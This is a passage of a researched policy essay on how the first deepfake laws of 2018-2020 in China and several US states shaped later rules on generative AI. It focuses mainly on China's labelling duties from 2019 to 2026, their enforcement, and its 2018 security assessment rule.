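# How the first deepfake rules shaped later law on generative and frontier AI

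## The first deepfake rules and how early law can bind later law

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording, made or altered with machine learning, that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. The name combines "deep learning" and "fake". Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, a term for images, audio, video or text that software has made or altered so that they can pass for real or human-made. Between 2018 and 2020, China and four American states wrote the first rules on this material, and members of the US Congress introduced the first federal bills.

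The legislators who wrote the first deepfake rules were mostly thinking of swapped faces. A few years later, legislators faced software that could produce almost any text, picture or voice on request, and many of the duties they chose for it resembled those of 2019: labels, security reviews, bans near elections and a right to sue. Some of these later duties grew out of the earlier ones, but lawmakers may have arrived at others independently. The difference matters because a duty kept mainly out of habit may fit a much more capable system badly.

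### What appeared in late 2017

According to Timothy Anderson of Stanford University, a Reddit user opened a forum on 2 November 2017 for pornographic videos edited to show the faces of famous actresses. Samantha Cole's *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (2017) brought the forum to wide attention that December. By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, forum members had built FakeApp, a program that let people without technical training make such videos.

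The usual technique needed hundreds or thousands of pictures of two people. A neural network's encoder learned to compress each face into a short numerical description of its pose and expression. Two decoders, one for each person, learned to rebuild that person's face from its description. To make the fake, the user ran footage of the first person through the encoder and then the second person's decoder, which drew the second person's face with the first person's expression.

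Nearly all early deepfakes were sexual. The lawyers Mirell and Geller (2019), who had both worked for the actors' union on California's bill, cite a cybersecurity firm's count in *Tracking Early State Legislative Efforts To Curb Deepfakes*. The firm found about 8,000 deepfake videos online in December 2018 and nearly 15,000 the following July, most of them pornographic and most of them of women in entertainment. Existing "revenge porn" laws covered real recordings shared without consent, but it was doubtful whether they covered composites. Virginia was the first state to close that gap. The Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019) widened the words "another person" in an existing crime to include someone whose image was used to make the picture. The change took effect on 1 July 2019, as the law firm Williams Mullen noted in *Virginia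 Takes First Step to Address "Deep Fake" Images and Video* (2019). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 602* (2019) gave victims a right to sue, and New York did the same a year later through the New York State Senate's *S05959* (2019). The New York act also covered digital replicas of dead celebrities, as Kelley Drye explained in *2021 Will Bring Expanded Protections for Publicity and Privacy Rights Under New York Law*.

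Legislators worried about election deception more than its frequency at the time would explain. In the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019), the sponsor of the Texas bill argued that the technology "likely cannot be constitutionally banned altogether" but that a narrow law could protect elections, perhaps its greatest potential target. In California, Assembly Member Marc Berman cited a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that someone had doctored, using only ordinary editing, to make her seem to slur her words. The law that followed, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019), accordingly covers manipulated media of candidates regardless of the tool used to make them.

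China's concern about deepfakes began with the misuse of people's faces and soon widened to false news and public order. In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in an old television drama, and the clip went viral. Two months later the national legislature was debating a ban on such fakes in its draft civil code. Shen Chunyao, a senior legislator, said that misuse of the technology harmed national security and the public interest as well as portrait rights, according to Cao's *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed* (2019). The ban became article 1019 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020). By then the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and two other ministries had already issued rules on online audio and video, *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), which banned using deep learning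 to make or spread false news. In its published answers to journalists, *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), the regulator said that deepfakes could concentrate and amplify risks to political security and social stability.

| Adopted or introduced | Where | Rule | In force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | US Congress | Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act: liability for deepfakes meant to facilitate a crime or civil wrong | Did not become law | Mirell and Geller |
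| 18 March 2019 | Virginia | HB 2678: extends a revenge-porn crime to composite images | 1 July 2019 | Virginia General Assembly |
| June 2019 | US Congress | DEEP FAKES Accountability Act: digital watermark on altered media | Did not become law | Mirell and Geller |
| June 2019 | Texas | SB 751: crime of making and spreading a deepfake video to sway an election | 1 September 2019 | Texas Senate Research Center |
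| 3 October 2019 | California | AB 602: right to sue over sexual deepfakes | 1 January 2020 | California Legislature |
| 3 October 2019 | California | AB 730: limits on deceptive media of candidates before an election | 1 January 2020 | California Legislature |
| 18 November 2019 | China | Audio and video rules: labels, security assessments, false-news ban | 1 January 2020 | Cyberspace Administration of China |
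| 28 May 2020 | China | Civil code, article 1019: no falsifying a person's image with information technology | 1 January 2021 | National People's Congress |
| 30 November 2020 | New York | S5959-D: right to sue over sexual deepfakes; rules on digital replicas | 30 May 2021 | New York State Senate |

### Generative AI, frontier models and Section 230

Generative AI is software that learns the patterns in a large body of text, images or sound and produces new material of the same kind. A face-swapping program is a narrow early case, since it must first learn two particular faces. A modern generator has already learned from a very wide range of examples, so a user only has to describe what they want. Chinese law covered the general category early, in its 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", a term that Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, equates with what people now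 call generative AI.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers often define the class by how much computation a developer used to train the model, because they can state that figure before anyone knows what the model will do. The first American deepfake laws instead targeted particular harmful acts, such as spreading a fake video of a candidate, by punishing the act or compensating its victims. In Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos*, Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer who specialised in the subject, predicted that legislators would continue to address particular conduct and leave the technology and its industry alone. A law that puts duties on a developer before any misuse therefore needs an explanation other than simple growth from the American statutes of 2019.

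Section 230, a US federal provision from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a person uploads a defamatory video, the victim can generally sue the uploader but not the website. The protection does not cover material the service creates itself, so a company whose model generates a picture is less protected than one that hosts a stranger's picture. States cannot override the provision. Virginia exempted internet providers from its 2019 amendment, and California specified in AB 730 that the law did not alter anyone's Section 230 immunity. The duties in both states therefore fell on individuals who made or spread the material, while the Chinese rules of the same year bound platforms as well as users.

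### Path dependence

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make some later choices easier or more likely than others, even when conditions change. The standard example comes from "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), by the economic historian Paul David. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David named three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of a system must fit one another, as a typist's training fits a keyboard. Costs must fall as more people adopt the same standard. Finally, people must be unable to recover what they have invested, such as months of practice.

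Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor. If they are right, QWERTY lasted because it was good enough, and its survival isn't evidence of a mistake. Much the same objection applies to law. An old rule may survive because replacing it is too difficult, or because nobody has thought of a better one.

Paul Pierson took the argument into political science in "Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics" (2000). He used "path dependence" narrowly, for processes in which each step along a path raises the relative benefit of staying on it. A simple model is an urn with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. Over many draws the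 share of red balls approaches a stable value, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1 and depends most on the first few draws. Pierson thought politics was more prone to this than markets because competition rarely eliminates a poor statute, politicians have short horizons, and those who gain authority from a rule can use it to defend the rule.

Oona Hathaway's "Path Dependence in the Law" (2001) distinguished three kinds of path dependence in courts. The first is Pierson's increasing returns. The second is evolutionary, with short bursts of change between long stable periods and each new form limited by what came before. The third concerns sequence, since the order in which cases reach a court can change the resulting doctrine. Common-law judges follow precedent, so the first decisions in a new field have outsized influence.

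Law can still change. "A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change" (2010), by James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, describes four ways in which institutions change. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, lawmakers add new rules and leave the old ones in place. In drift, the text stays the same while the world changes. In conversion, officials use an existing rule for a new purpose. Mahoney and Thelen expected layering where opponents can block repeal and the text leaves officials little room to reinterpret it.

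The first deepfake laws already fit these categories, because most of them changed older laws. Virginia's law was an example of layering, as was that of Texas, where legislators added two subsections to an existing section of the election code. California's election law went through drift and then displacement. A 1998 act covered photographs in which a campaign pasted a candidate's image into a scene with other people, but for two decades nobody updated it for video or sound. The California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730* (2019) explains that AB 730 replaced it. The older act already exempted pictures that carried a disclaimer, so the exemptions for labelled content in California laws of the 2020s may go back to concerns about Photoshop and a 1997 state legislative campaign in Illinois, in which a candidate put his own face into a photograph of a bill signing.

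### How early law constrains later drafters

Copying is the simplest mechanism. A tested phrase saves a drafter time and carries less risk than a new one. When the Chinese regulator finished its rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021, it added a ban on algorithmically generated fake news. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* notes that this ban parallels article 11 of the 2019 audio and video rules. California legislators have kept the phrase "materially deceptive" from AB 730 (2019), and the official digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) begins by describing the 2019 ban as existing law. It is a little surprising that the ban was still in force, because the 2019 bill had set it to expire on 1 January 2023.

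Governments tend to assign a subject to the agency that has handled it before. The central mission of the Cyberspace Administration of China, founded in 2014, was online content, and Sheehan describes how it expanded into cybersecurity and data. In 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee put both on its list of topics for legislation, and the same regulator then drafted the rules of 2021, 2022 and 2023. Shi Lin, who led the 2019 committee, also went on to head the alliance's committee on AI safety and security, founded in September 2023. A content regulator is likely to see a new technology first as a source of content, and this is probably the strongest reason to expect continuity in China. American state legislatures had no comparable agency for synthetic media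 in 2019.

Money already spent on compliance should matter too, since a company that has built a labelling system or a filing department would prefer new rules that let it keep using what it built. The evidence for this is thinner. An engineering manager at a Chinese delivery platform told Sheehan that adjusting its algorithm became a top engineering priority in 2022, after the recommendation rules appeared. That shows firms spending in response to regulation, but not that the spending shaped any later rule. A firm with a cheap old system might equally lobby against new rules that require a more demanding one.

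Court rulings can close off an approach entirely, which pushes legislators toward those the courts still allow. When California legislators debated AB 730, newspaper publishers cited a 2016 federal appeals decision against an Ohio law on false campaign statements, so the debate over deepfakes started from existing free-speech law. In 2023 a Texas appeals court held that an older offence in the same section Texas had amended was unconstitutional, according to TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024). In 2025 a federal judge blocked California's newer election deepfake laws, one under the First Amendment and the other, as applied to two platforms, under Section 230, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

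Chinese regulators face fewer such obstacles. They often issue a rough rule quickly, then issue another that clarifies or adds to it. Sheehan thinks this is often deliberate. Layering rules in China can be a way of experimenting, and if a tool remains after several rounds, officials may have kept it because they found it useful.

### Telling inheritance from resemblance

Two laws can look alike for several reasons, so a claim of descent needs a trace that someone can check. Four kinds count:

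- a cross-reference, where the later text cites, amends or names the earlier one as its basis;
- a copied definition, or wording too particular to be a coincidence;
- the same agency or the same drafters;
- a statement in the legislative record that the earlier law was the model or the starting point.

A cross-reference is nearly conclusive evidence of an earlier law's influence on the clause it concerns. A bill in the California Legislature's 2021–2022 session amends the election section by citing the 2019 chapter that created it, and the California Assembly's 2025 committee analysis, *AB 621*, describes a bill that "recasts and expands" the section AB 602 added to the civil code. A shared agency is weaker evidence on its own, because the Cyberspace Administration of China would have written China's generative AI rules whether or not it reused its old tools.

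AB 730 clearly descends from the 1998 act, which it repealed and replaced for reasons given by the California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting. A link to the Texas law is harder to establish. The committee described that law in its analysis, so California legislators knew of it, but this does not show that they copied it. The two laws differ considerably. Texas created a criminal offence covering videos made with intent to deceive, within 30 days of an election. California wrote a civil rule with a 60-day window, an exemption for disclosed manipulation and a definition that depends on what a reasonable person would believe.

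When similar rules show no trace of borrowing, lawmakers may have reached the same obvious answer independently. Between June and November 2019, a member of Congress proposed watermarks on altered media, California exempted election media that carried a disclosure, and China required conspicuous labels. The texts do not cite one another, and most people who considered the problem briefly would think of telling people that a video is fake.

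The two sets of rules may also have drawn on a common source. Berman's statement in support of AB 730 cited the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, on the dangers of deepfakes. *Beijing Youth Daily* had cited a Carnegie video on the same subject in February 2019, and Sheehan found that almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media drew on American research. This shows that concerns about deepfakes were shared, but not that any Chinese official took a particular duty from American sources.

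The test is biased because California publishes committee analyses that list a bill's predecessors and the arguments against it, while most Chinese drafting is done in private. A missing trace is therefore stronger evidence against influence in California than in China. Even a clear trace proves only that the later rule descends from the earlier one. Showing path dependence would also require evidence that the earlier rule made an alternative harder to adopt, such as a failed repeal, a court decision ruling out the alternative, or an agency keeping a familiar tool after conditions had changed.

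## China's labelling duty, from face-swap videos to all generated content

In February 2019, a face-swap video went viral in China. A user called "Face Change Bro" had replaced Athena Chu's face with that of the actress Yang Mi in a clip from the 1994 television series *Legend of the Condor Heroes*. Sheehan recounts that the user removed the video and apologised within two days. The civil code article that followed gave the person in the picture a legal claim, but it placed no specific duty on the app that made a fake or the site that showed it.

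Zao, an app that let people put their own faces into film and television scenes, drew attention to those companies when it came out in August 2019. Within days it had more downloads than any other app in Apple's Chinese store. Press and online discussion turned to privacy and misinformation, and journalists asked the deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China about regulating the app. The audio and video rules followed on 18 November. Sheehan calls them "likely a slapdash response" to the outcry, and the timing makes that plausible. But the regulator did not mention Zao when it explained the rules to journalists. It said deepfakes were adding to existing risks in a market of 759 million online video users, which would have been reason enough to regulate without the app.

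### What the 2019 rules required

The rules apply to any service that lets the public make, publish or spread audio and video online, so they cover face-swapping apps as well as video platforms. Under article 8, a service must verify its users' real identities, for example by identity card number, mobile phone number or an organisation's registration code. Users who refuse cannot publish. This duty comes from the Cybersecurity Law, which the article cites, and was not a response to deepfakes. It still affects how the other rules work, because the authorities can use a verified account to trace a clip to the person who posted it.

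China's labelling duty begins with Article 11, which requires both services and users to put a conspicuous label on "non-genuine" audio or video made with deep learning, virtual reality or similar new technology. It also bans using the same technology to make or spread false news, even if the news is labelled. Services that repost audio or video news may take it only from organisations on the state's approved list. The drafters did not define "non-genuine" or specify the label's wording or placement. Sheehan suspects the vagueness may have been intentional.

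Article 12 made the label a condition for distributing synthetic material. Services must use technology that detects both illegal and non-genuine material. When a service finds illegal material, it must stop transmitting it, prevent its spread by deletion or similar means, keep a record and report to the authorities. When it finds synthetic material without a label, it must stop transmission at once and may resume only after adding one. The regulator had barely begun to study such detection tools when the rules took effect on 1 January 2020. According to Sheehan, the industry committee it had commissioned only started asking companies that month for descriptions of their software for making and detecting deepfakes.

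Two further articles complete the set. Article 13 deals with rumours that users spread by means of fake images, audio or video. The service must promptly take steps to refute them and must file the details with the internet, culture and broadcasting authorities. Article 16 covers companies that supply technical support to audio and video services, but it asks little of them. They must obey existing law and national standards and keep networks secure. A firm that sold a face-swapping model to an app therefore had no labelling duty of its own. (Article 10, on security assessments for some new services, belongs to a separate line of regulation.)

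The rules contain no fines of their own. Article 18 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law and four older sets of internet rules, so officials could act quickly without asking a higher body for new powers. Later Chinese labelling rules mostly work the same way.

### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, also runs streaming services, a film studio and a large games business, so it had much to gain from generated media and some reason to fear a law written against fakes. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report whose title called 2020 the first year of commercial "deep synthesis". According to Sheehan's summary, the report argued that calling all AI-generated content "deepfakes" was unscientific and stigmatised a technology with uses in entertainment, education and health care. The report acknowledged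 fraud, misinformation and election interference, and surveyed American and European bills, but urged governments not to rush, arguing that deep synthesis "won't erode truth in society".

According to Sheehan, the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. The Central Committee's list of legislative topics from December 2020 still used the word "deepfakes". The regulator's draft of January 2022 used "deep synthesis" instead, but its explanatory note, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) reproduces in Chinese, cites the Central Committee's instruction on deepfakes as a reason for making the rules.

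According to Sheehan, it remains unknown how the term entered the drafting. Tencent's government relations staff may have pushed for it, or officials may have picked it up once it was in circulation. He is equally cautious about whether Tencent influenced the rule's scope. Tencent's report described many kinds of generated media to show how useful they were, and the regulator then adopted a definition about as broad. If the report contributed to that, Tencent helped to bring more of its own products under regulation, but officials may have been planning a broad rule anyway. There is fairly good evidence that the name came from Tencent, since nobody in state media seems to have used it earlier, but much weaker evidence that the breadth did.

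Article 23 of the final provisions defines deep synthesis broadly, as the use of generative algorithms, such as those based on deep learning, to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. It then lists six groups of techniques. In the English text of AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), the first group includes "question-and-answer dialogues". The January 2022 draft already contained this item. Three ministries signed the final version on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

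So when chatbots became popular, Chinese law already required their providers to verify users, review inputs and outputs, and label text that might mislead people. Sheehan adds that the drafters had not foreseen how capable or popular language models would become. The list supports this, since it includes dialogue as just one item alongside changing the style of a text. The drafters did update the list for images without biometric features. The January draft mentioned only enhancement and repair, but the final version puts image generation first. Several text-to-image generators were released to the public between the two versions, which may explain the addition.

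### The label in the 2022 provisions

The 2022 provisions split the single label of 2019 into a hidden one and a visible one. Article 16 created China's first duty to add a hidden label. It requires providers of generating services to use technical measures to add a mark that does not affect use of the content, and to keep logs. Article 17 requires a visible label where a service might confuse or mislead the public. It lists chat and writing tools that simulate a person, synthetic or imitated voices, generated or swapped faces, immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. Services outside these cases must at least offer users a labelling function. Article 18 forbids anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or hide either kind of label.

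The link between the provisions and the 2019 audio and video rules is well documented, although most of the evidence is in the draft. The draft's explanatory note lists the 2019 rules among the earlier documents whose requirements the regulator wanted to clarify and refine. Draft article 15 also repeated, almost word for word, the 2019 duty to halt unlabelled material until it was labelled. The final provisions do not cite the 2019 rules as a legal basis, and they contain no version of draft article 15. But they do not repeal the 2019 rules, so on paper a video platform still had to stop unlabelled synthetic video, while no equivalent duty existed for text.

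The labelling duty became lighter in other ways between the draft and the final text. The draft required visible labels for every listed service, and the final text added the condition about confusing the public. The draft also required a hidden mark inside the content so that the provider could identify and trace it after publication. Article 16 of the final text requires a mark without these details. The final text also replaced the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for labelling failures with a reference to other laws.

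The 2022 provisions also moved the duty from whoever made or spread the material, as in 2019, mainly to the company that ran the generator. This was sensible, because that company knows its output is synthetic and doesn't need to detect anything. But a labelled video could lose its label, and the new provisions gave no specific instructions to the platform where it appeared next.

Hine and Floridi (2022), in *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, criticised the draft on different grounds. In their view, it made platforms more responsible for preserving social stability, which could restrict online freedoms, and showed a ruling party preparing to protect itself from a new technology. The later revisions partly support their view. The Cyberspace Administration of China and its partner ministries added harm to the "nation's image" to the prohibited uses in article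 6 and to the conditions for a security assessment in article 15. But article 6 no longer bans all "false information", though it still bans false news and whatever other laws prohibit.

Most of the harm to free expression comes from the duties that accompany the label. Labelling a satirical video as synthetic does not suppress it, but requiring the provider to screen what users type, combined with verified identities and stored logs, may well discourage somebody from making it. The hidden mark adds to this deterrent if it lets an official ask the provider which account made a particular file.

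The regulator left the labelling duty almost unchanged in the interim measures on generative AI of July 2023, even though the technology was much more powerful. Sheehan notes that the measures required providers to meet their existing obligations under the earlier rules, and article 12 requires them to label images, video and other output in line with the deep synthesis provisions.

### The 2025 labelling measures

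Four agencies issued the next text in March 2025, with effect from 1 September. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has 14 articles, and the two central ones explicitly build on the 2022 provisions. Article 4 sets out how to make a visible label in the cases that article 17 of the 2022 provisions covers. Article 5 does the same for the hidden label that article 16 requires.

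| Rules | In force | Who must label | Visible label | Hidden label | If a platform finds no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video rules | 1 January 2020 | Service and user | On "non-genuine" audio and video | None | Stop transmission until labelled |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 10 January 2023 | Provider of the generating service | Any medium, where the public might be misled | A mark that does not affect use | No specific duty |
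| Labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Generating service, platform and user | Same cases, with positions set for each medium | File metadata; watermark encouraged | Check for other signs and add a graded notice |

Article 4 uses the cases in article 17, so the condition about misleading the public applies to it too. The visible label is therefore not compulsory for all generated content, though short accounts of the measures often imply that it is. The metadata duty in article 5 has no such condition.

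The form of the visible label depends on the medium. For text, a provider may put a notice at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, or display one in the interface around the text. A chatbot can therefore comply with a permanent notice beside the conversation. Audio needs a spoken notice, a recognisable rhythm or a prominent notice in the interface. Images need a notice in a suitable place. A video needs one on its opening frame and another around the player. Notices in the middle and at the end are optional. If the service lets users download, copy or export the material, the file must also contain a visible label.

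The hidden label goes into the metadata, the descriptive information at the head of the file. It records that the content is generated and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. In its published answers about the measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it wanted to establish which content is generated, who generated it and where it came from.

A mandatory national standard on labelling methods took effect on the same day. It specifies how to carry out the duties that the measures assign, including the form of the visible signs and of the metadata. It also reserves fields for information about whether a label is complete and matches its content, so later versions could add checks against tampering.

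The measures also extend the duty to app stores, which must ask developers whether their products generate content and, if so, check their labelling materials. Providers must explain their labels in the user agreement and submit their labelling materials when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment.

### A video that loses its metadata

Suppose someone asks a Chinese video generator for a clip of a flooded street in a real city. The service puts a visible label on the opening frame and writes the three pieces of information into the metadata. The user downloads the file with both labels intact and sends it to a friend through a program that compresses the video and discards the metadata. The friend then cuts the first few seconds. This may remove the visible label, because the measures require one inside a video only on the opening frame. The friend posts the clip on a short-video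 platform.

Article 6 requires the platform to check the metadata first. If the metadata had survived and clearly identified the clip as generated, the platform would have to tell viewers that it *is* generated. Here the platform finds none. If the friend declares the clip as AI-made, the platform must add a notice that it *may be* generated. If the friend does not, but the platform detects a remaining visible label or other traces of generation, the notice must call the clip *suspected* generated content. In all three cases, the platform also adds its own name or code and a new reference number to the metadata, which helps the next platform that receives the file.

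If the friend doesn't declare that the clip is generated and the platform doesn't detect it, the clip appears without any notice. The friend has broken article 10, which requires users to declare generated content when they post it, but nobody may ever find out. Labelling depends on surviving metadata, honest users or good detectors, and a determined deceiver can easily strip the metadata and skip the declaration.

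The weaker wording for a user's declaration makes sense because users can make false declarations, even though the person who posted a clip often knows best how it was made. Someone could post genuine footage of an accident and call it AI-made to discredit it. Article 10 forbids forging labels or using improper labelling to harm others, and the words "may be" limit the damage if somebody tries. A "suspected" notice on a genuine video could do similar harm. None of the 14 articles provides a specific way to contest such a notice, although the 2019 rules require audio and video services to accept complaints.

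The 2019 rules required a platform that found the flood clip without a label to stop showing it until it had one. Under the 2025 measures, the platform can add the notice itself and leave the clip online. This is easier to apply at scale, because a platform can label material "suspected" on evidence that would hardly justify taking it down.

### Unlabelled output and optional watermarks

Article 9 lets a provider supply output without a visible label if the user asks for it. A film studio or an advertising agency, for example, may not want a notice on the first frame of every shot. The regulator said it included the exception in response to industry needs. The user agreement must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep logs, including who received the material, for at least six months. The user must still declare the material and add a visible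 label before showing it to the public.

The exception covers only visible labels, so providers must still include the metadata. It replaces a label that anyone can see with a record of who requested the output, which helps investigators afterwards. If someone publishes unlabelled output a year after generating it, the provider may already have deleted that record, and the metadata may be gone too.

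Watermarks would close part of this gap. A watermark is in the content itself, for example in a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, so it can survive copying that discards metadata. Text is harder to mark because words copied from a chat window into an email carry no file header, so a hidden mark has to be in the choice of words or characters. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. The regulator explained that hidden marks in text and digital watermarks in multimedia files were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. It presented text symbols, audio rhythms and metadata as cheap methods that firms could apply immediately.

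The 2025 measures settled an ambiguity from 2022 about the form of the hidden label. Sheehan, writing in 2024, read article 16 as requiring a digital watermark in all generated or edited content, but the measures cite the same article and make metadata the compulsory form. The January 2022 draft had asked for a mark inside the content that would let the provider trace it, so the requirement became less demanding over three years in which generators improved greatly. The regulator's choice is understandable, because a compulsory watermark that many firms could not implement would have been widely ignored, but metadata is the easiest mark to lose.

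### Enforcement since September 2025

Early enforcement focused on deception. In November 2025 the regulator penalised accounts that used AI to imitate public figures in livestreams and short videos for misleading marketing (Jiang, 2025, *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content*). A larger campaign followed in February 2026. The authorities announced penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The campaign covered Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat, and *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) described it as the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory.

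The violations in that campaign included invented stories, false incidents and impersonation. Many would have been illegal even if correctly labelled. The lack of a label gave officials another ground for action, probably an easier one, since they can show that a label is missing without proving that a story is untrue.

In April 2026 the regulator turned to toolmakers, summoning the operators of three products from ByteDance, the company that owns Douyin and created TikTok, for failing to label generated content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies the products as the video editor CapCut, the virtual-character app Catbox and the generator Dreamina. According to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), the authorities' measures included inquiries, correction orders, warnings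 and penalties for the individuals responsible. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reported that the regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures of 2023 and the labelling rules together. It needed the older texts because the labelling rules set no penalties of their own.

Later totals are larger and harder to interpret. In May 2026 Yicai Global (2026) reported that the regulator had taken down more than 520,000 short videos and penalised over 68,000 accounts since January in a drive to standardise short-video labels. In March it had also directed 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools. That month the regulator announced penalties for more than 98,000 accounts that published news and commentary, but *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) lists missing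 AI labels as only one of several faults, which also included failing to cite sources.

Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by September a general campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. The regulator also said that the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had stepped up their compliance with the labelling rules. All these figures come from the regulator and cover only what it caught. They show that officials take the duty seriously, but without an estimate of how much generated material circulates unlabelled, they are weak evidence of how many people comply.

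### Companions, dramas and digital humans

In 2026 Chinese agencies applied the labelling duty to a series of new products. Rules on AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship, took effect on 15 July. According to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a provider must meet the general labelling duty and also remind users that they are dealing with an AI service, not a person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat the reminder prominently, for example in a pop-up window. The rules do not cover customer service, study aids or work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction.

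The 2019 label was for viewers who might mistake a fake for a recording. The pop-up is meant to interrupt a user's attachment to an AI companion. Somebody who has talked to one every evening for months presumably already knows that it is an AI.

Since 1 September 2026, makers of very short serial dramas have also had to place a prominent notice in every episode they generate with AI (Hong Kong China News Agency, *中國9月起施行新規*, 2026). Labelling each episode makes sense because people often watch these dramas one clip at a time.

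Other parts of the 2019 rules have close counterparts in a proposal for the whole internet. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published a second draft revision of its general rules on internet information services. Article 19 would require services to verify users' identities, and article 31 would require them to refute and report false information, whatever technology produced it. Article 31 is worded much like article 13 of the 2019 rules and article 11 of the 2022 rules. But this is weak evidence that it descends from the deepfake rules, because Chinese internet regulators were concerned with controlling rumours before deepfakes existed.

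The Cyberspace Administration of China proposed the most demanding label so far in draft rules on "digital humans", published on 3 April 2026. A digital human is a virtual figure with a human appearance, such as a presenter who sells goods in a livestream. Article 13 would require the words "digital human" to stay prominently visible in the area where the figure appears for as long as the service runs. The duty would apply to the provider, the business that uses the figure and the platform that shows it. Unlike the label on an ordinary generated video, which can be removed by cutting the opening seconds, this label would remain after such a cut.

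The definition extends beyond generative AI to figures that a real person controls, for example through motion capture, and figures made with ordinary computer graphics. A virtual figure played by a human performer would therefore need the label even if AI had generated none of its words or movements. Unlike the 2019 rules, which depended on the use of deep learning or similar new technology, this draft depends on what the audience sees.

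The draft also continues the other response to the face-swap video, the protection of a person's likeness. It would require separate consent before anyone uses a person's sensitive information to build a digital human, and it would ban "virtual intimate relationships" with users under 18, as GDN Online reported. Some of this protection already exists without the draft. Under guidelines the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026, making or spreading a recognisable AI replica of someone's face or voice without consent infringes that person's rights, even if the replica is labelled. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), an AI provider can also be liable if it learns that its system has produced infringing content and does not act in time.

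The digital human rules were still a draft in August 2026. That month, Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, called on the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies to put them into effect soon, with detailed lists of responsibilities and penalties.

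## China's security assessments and filings, from online services to models

Besides labels for the audience, the other main tool in China's 2019 audio and video rules was the security assessment. In Chinese law, this is a review of a service's risks, mainly to public opinion and public order. The company normally does the review itself and sends a report to the authorities. They had begun using these assessments before deepfakes became a legal problem.

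### The 2018 assessment rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China's general rule on security assessments took effect on 30 November 2018. It covers internet services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity" (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018). In practice, this means any service where people can express their views or be mobilized to act together. The rule lists forums, microblogs, chat groups, short videos and livestreaming, among others.

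A company must assess itself when it launches such a service, or when new technology greatly changes the service's influence on the public. It must also do so when its user base grows markedly, when harmful information spreads despite its safeguards, or when officials order it to. The company must submit its report before a launch or the introduction of new technology, and within 30 working days in the other cases. The local internet regulator and the police review the report on paper. They can order the company to repeat the assessment, and they may inspect its premises.

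The rule lists eight things to assess, none of which concerns the design of an algorithm. They include identity checks, moderation staff, logs of what each user posted and from which device, and arrangements for helping police and state security investigators. One item mentions "the risk of losing control over social mobilization", a concern about crowds.

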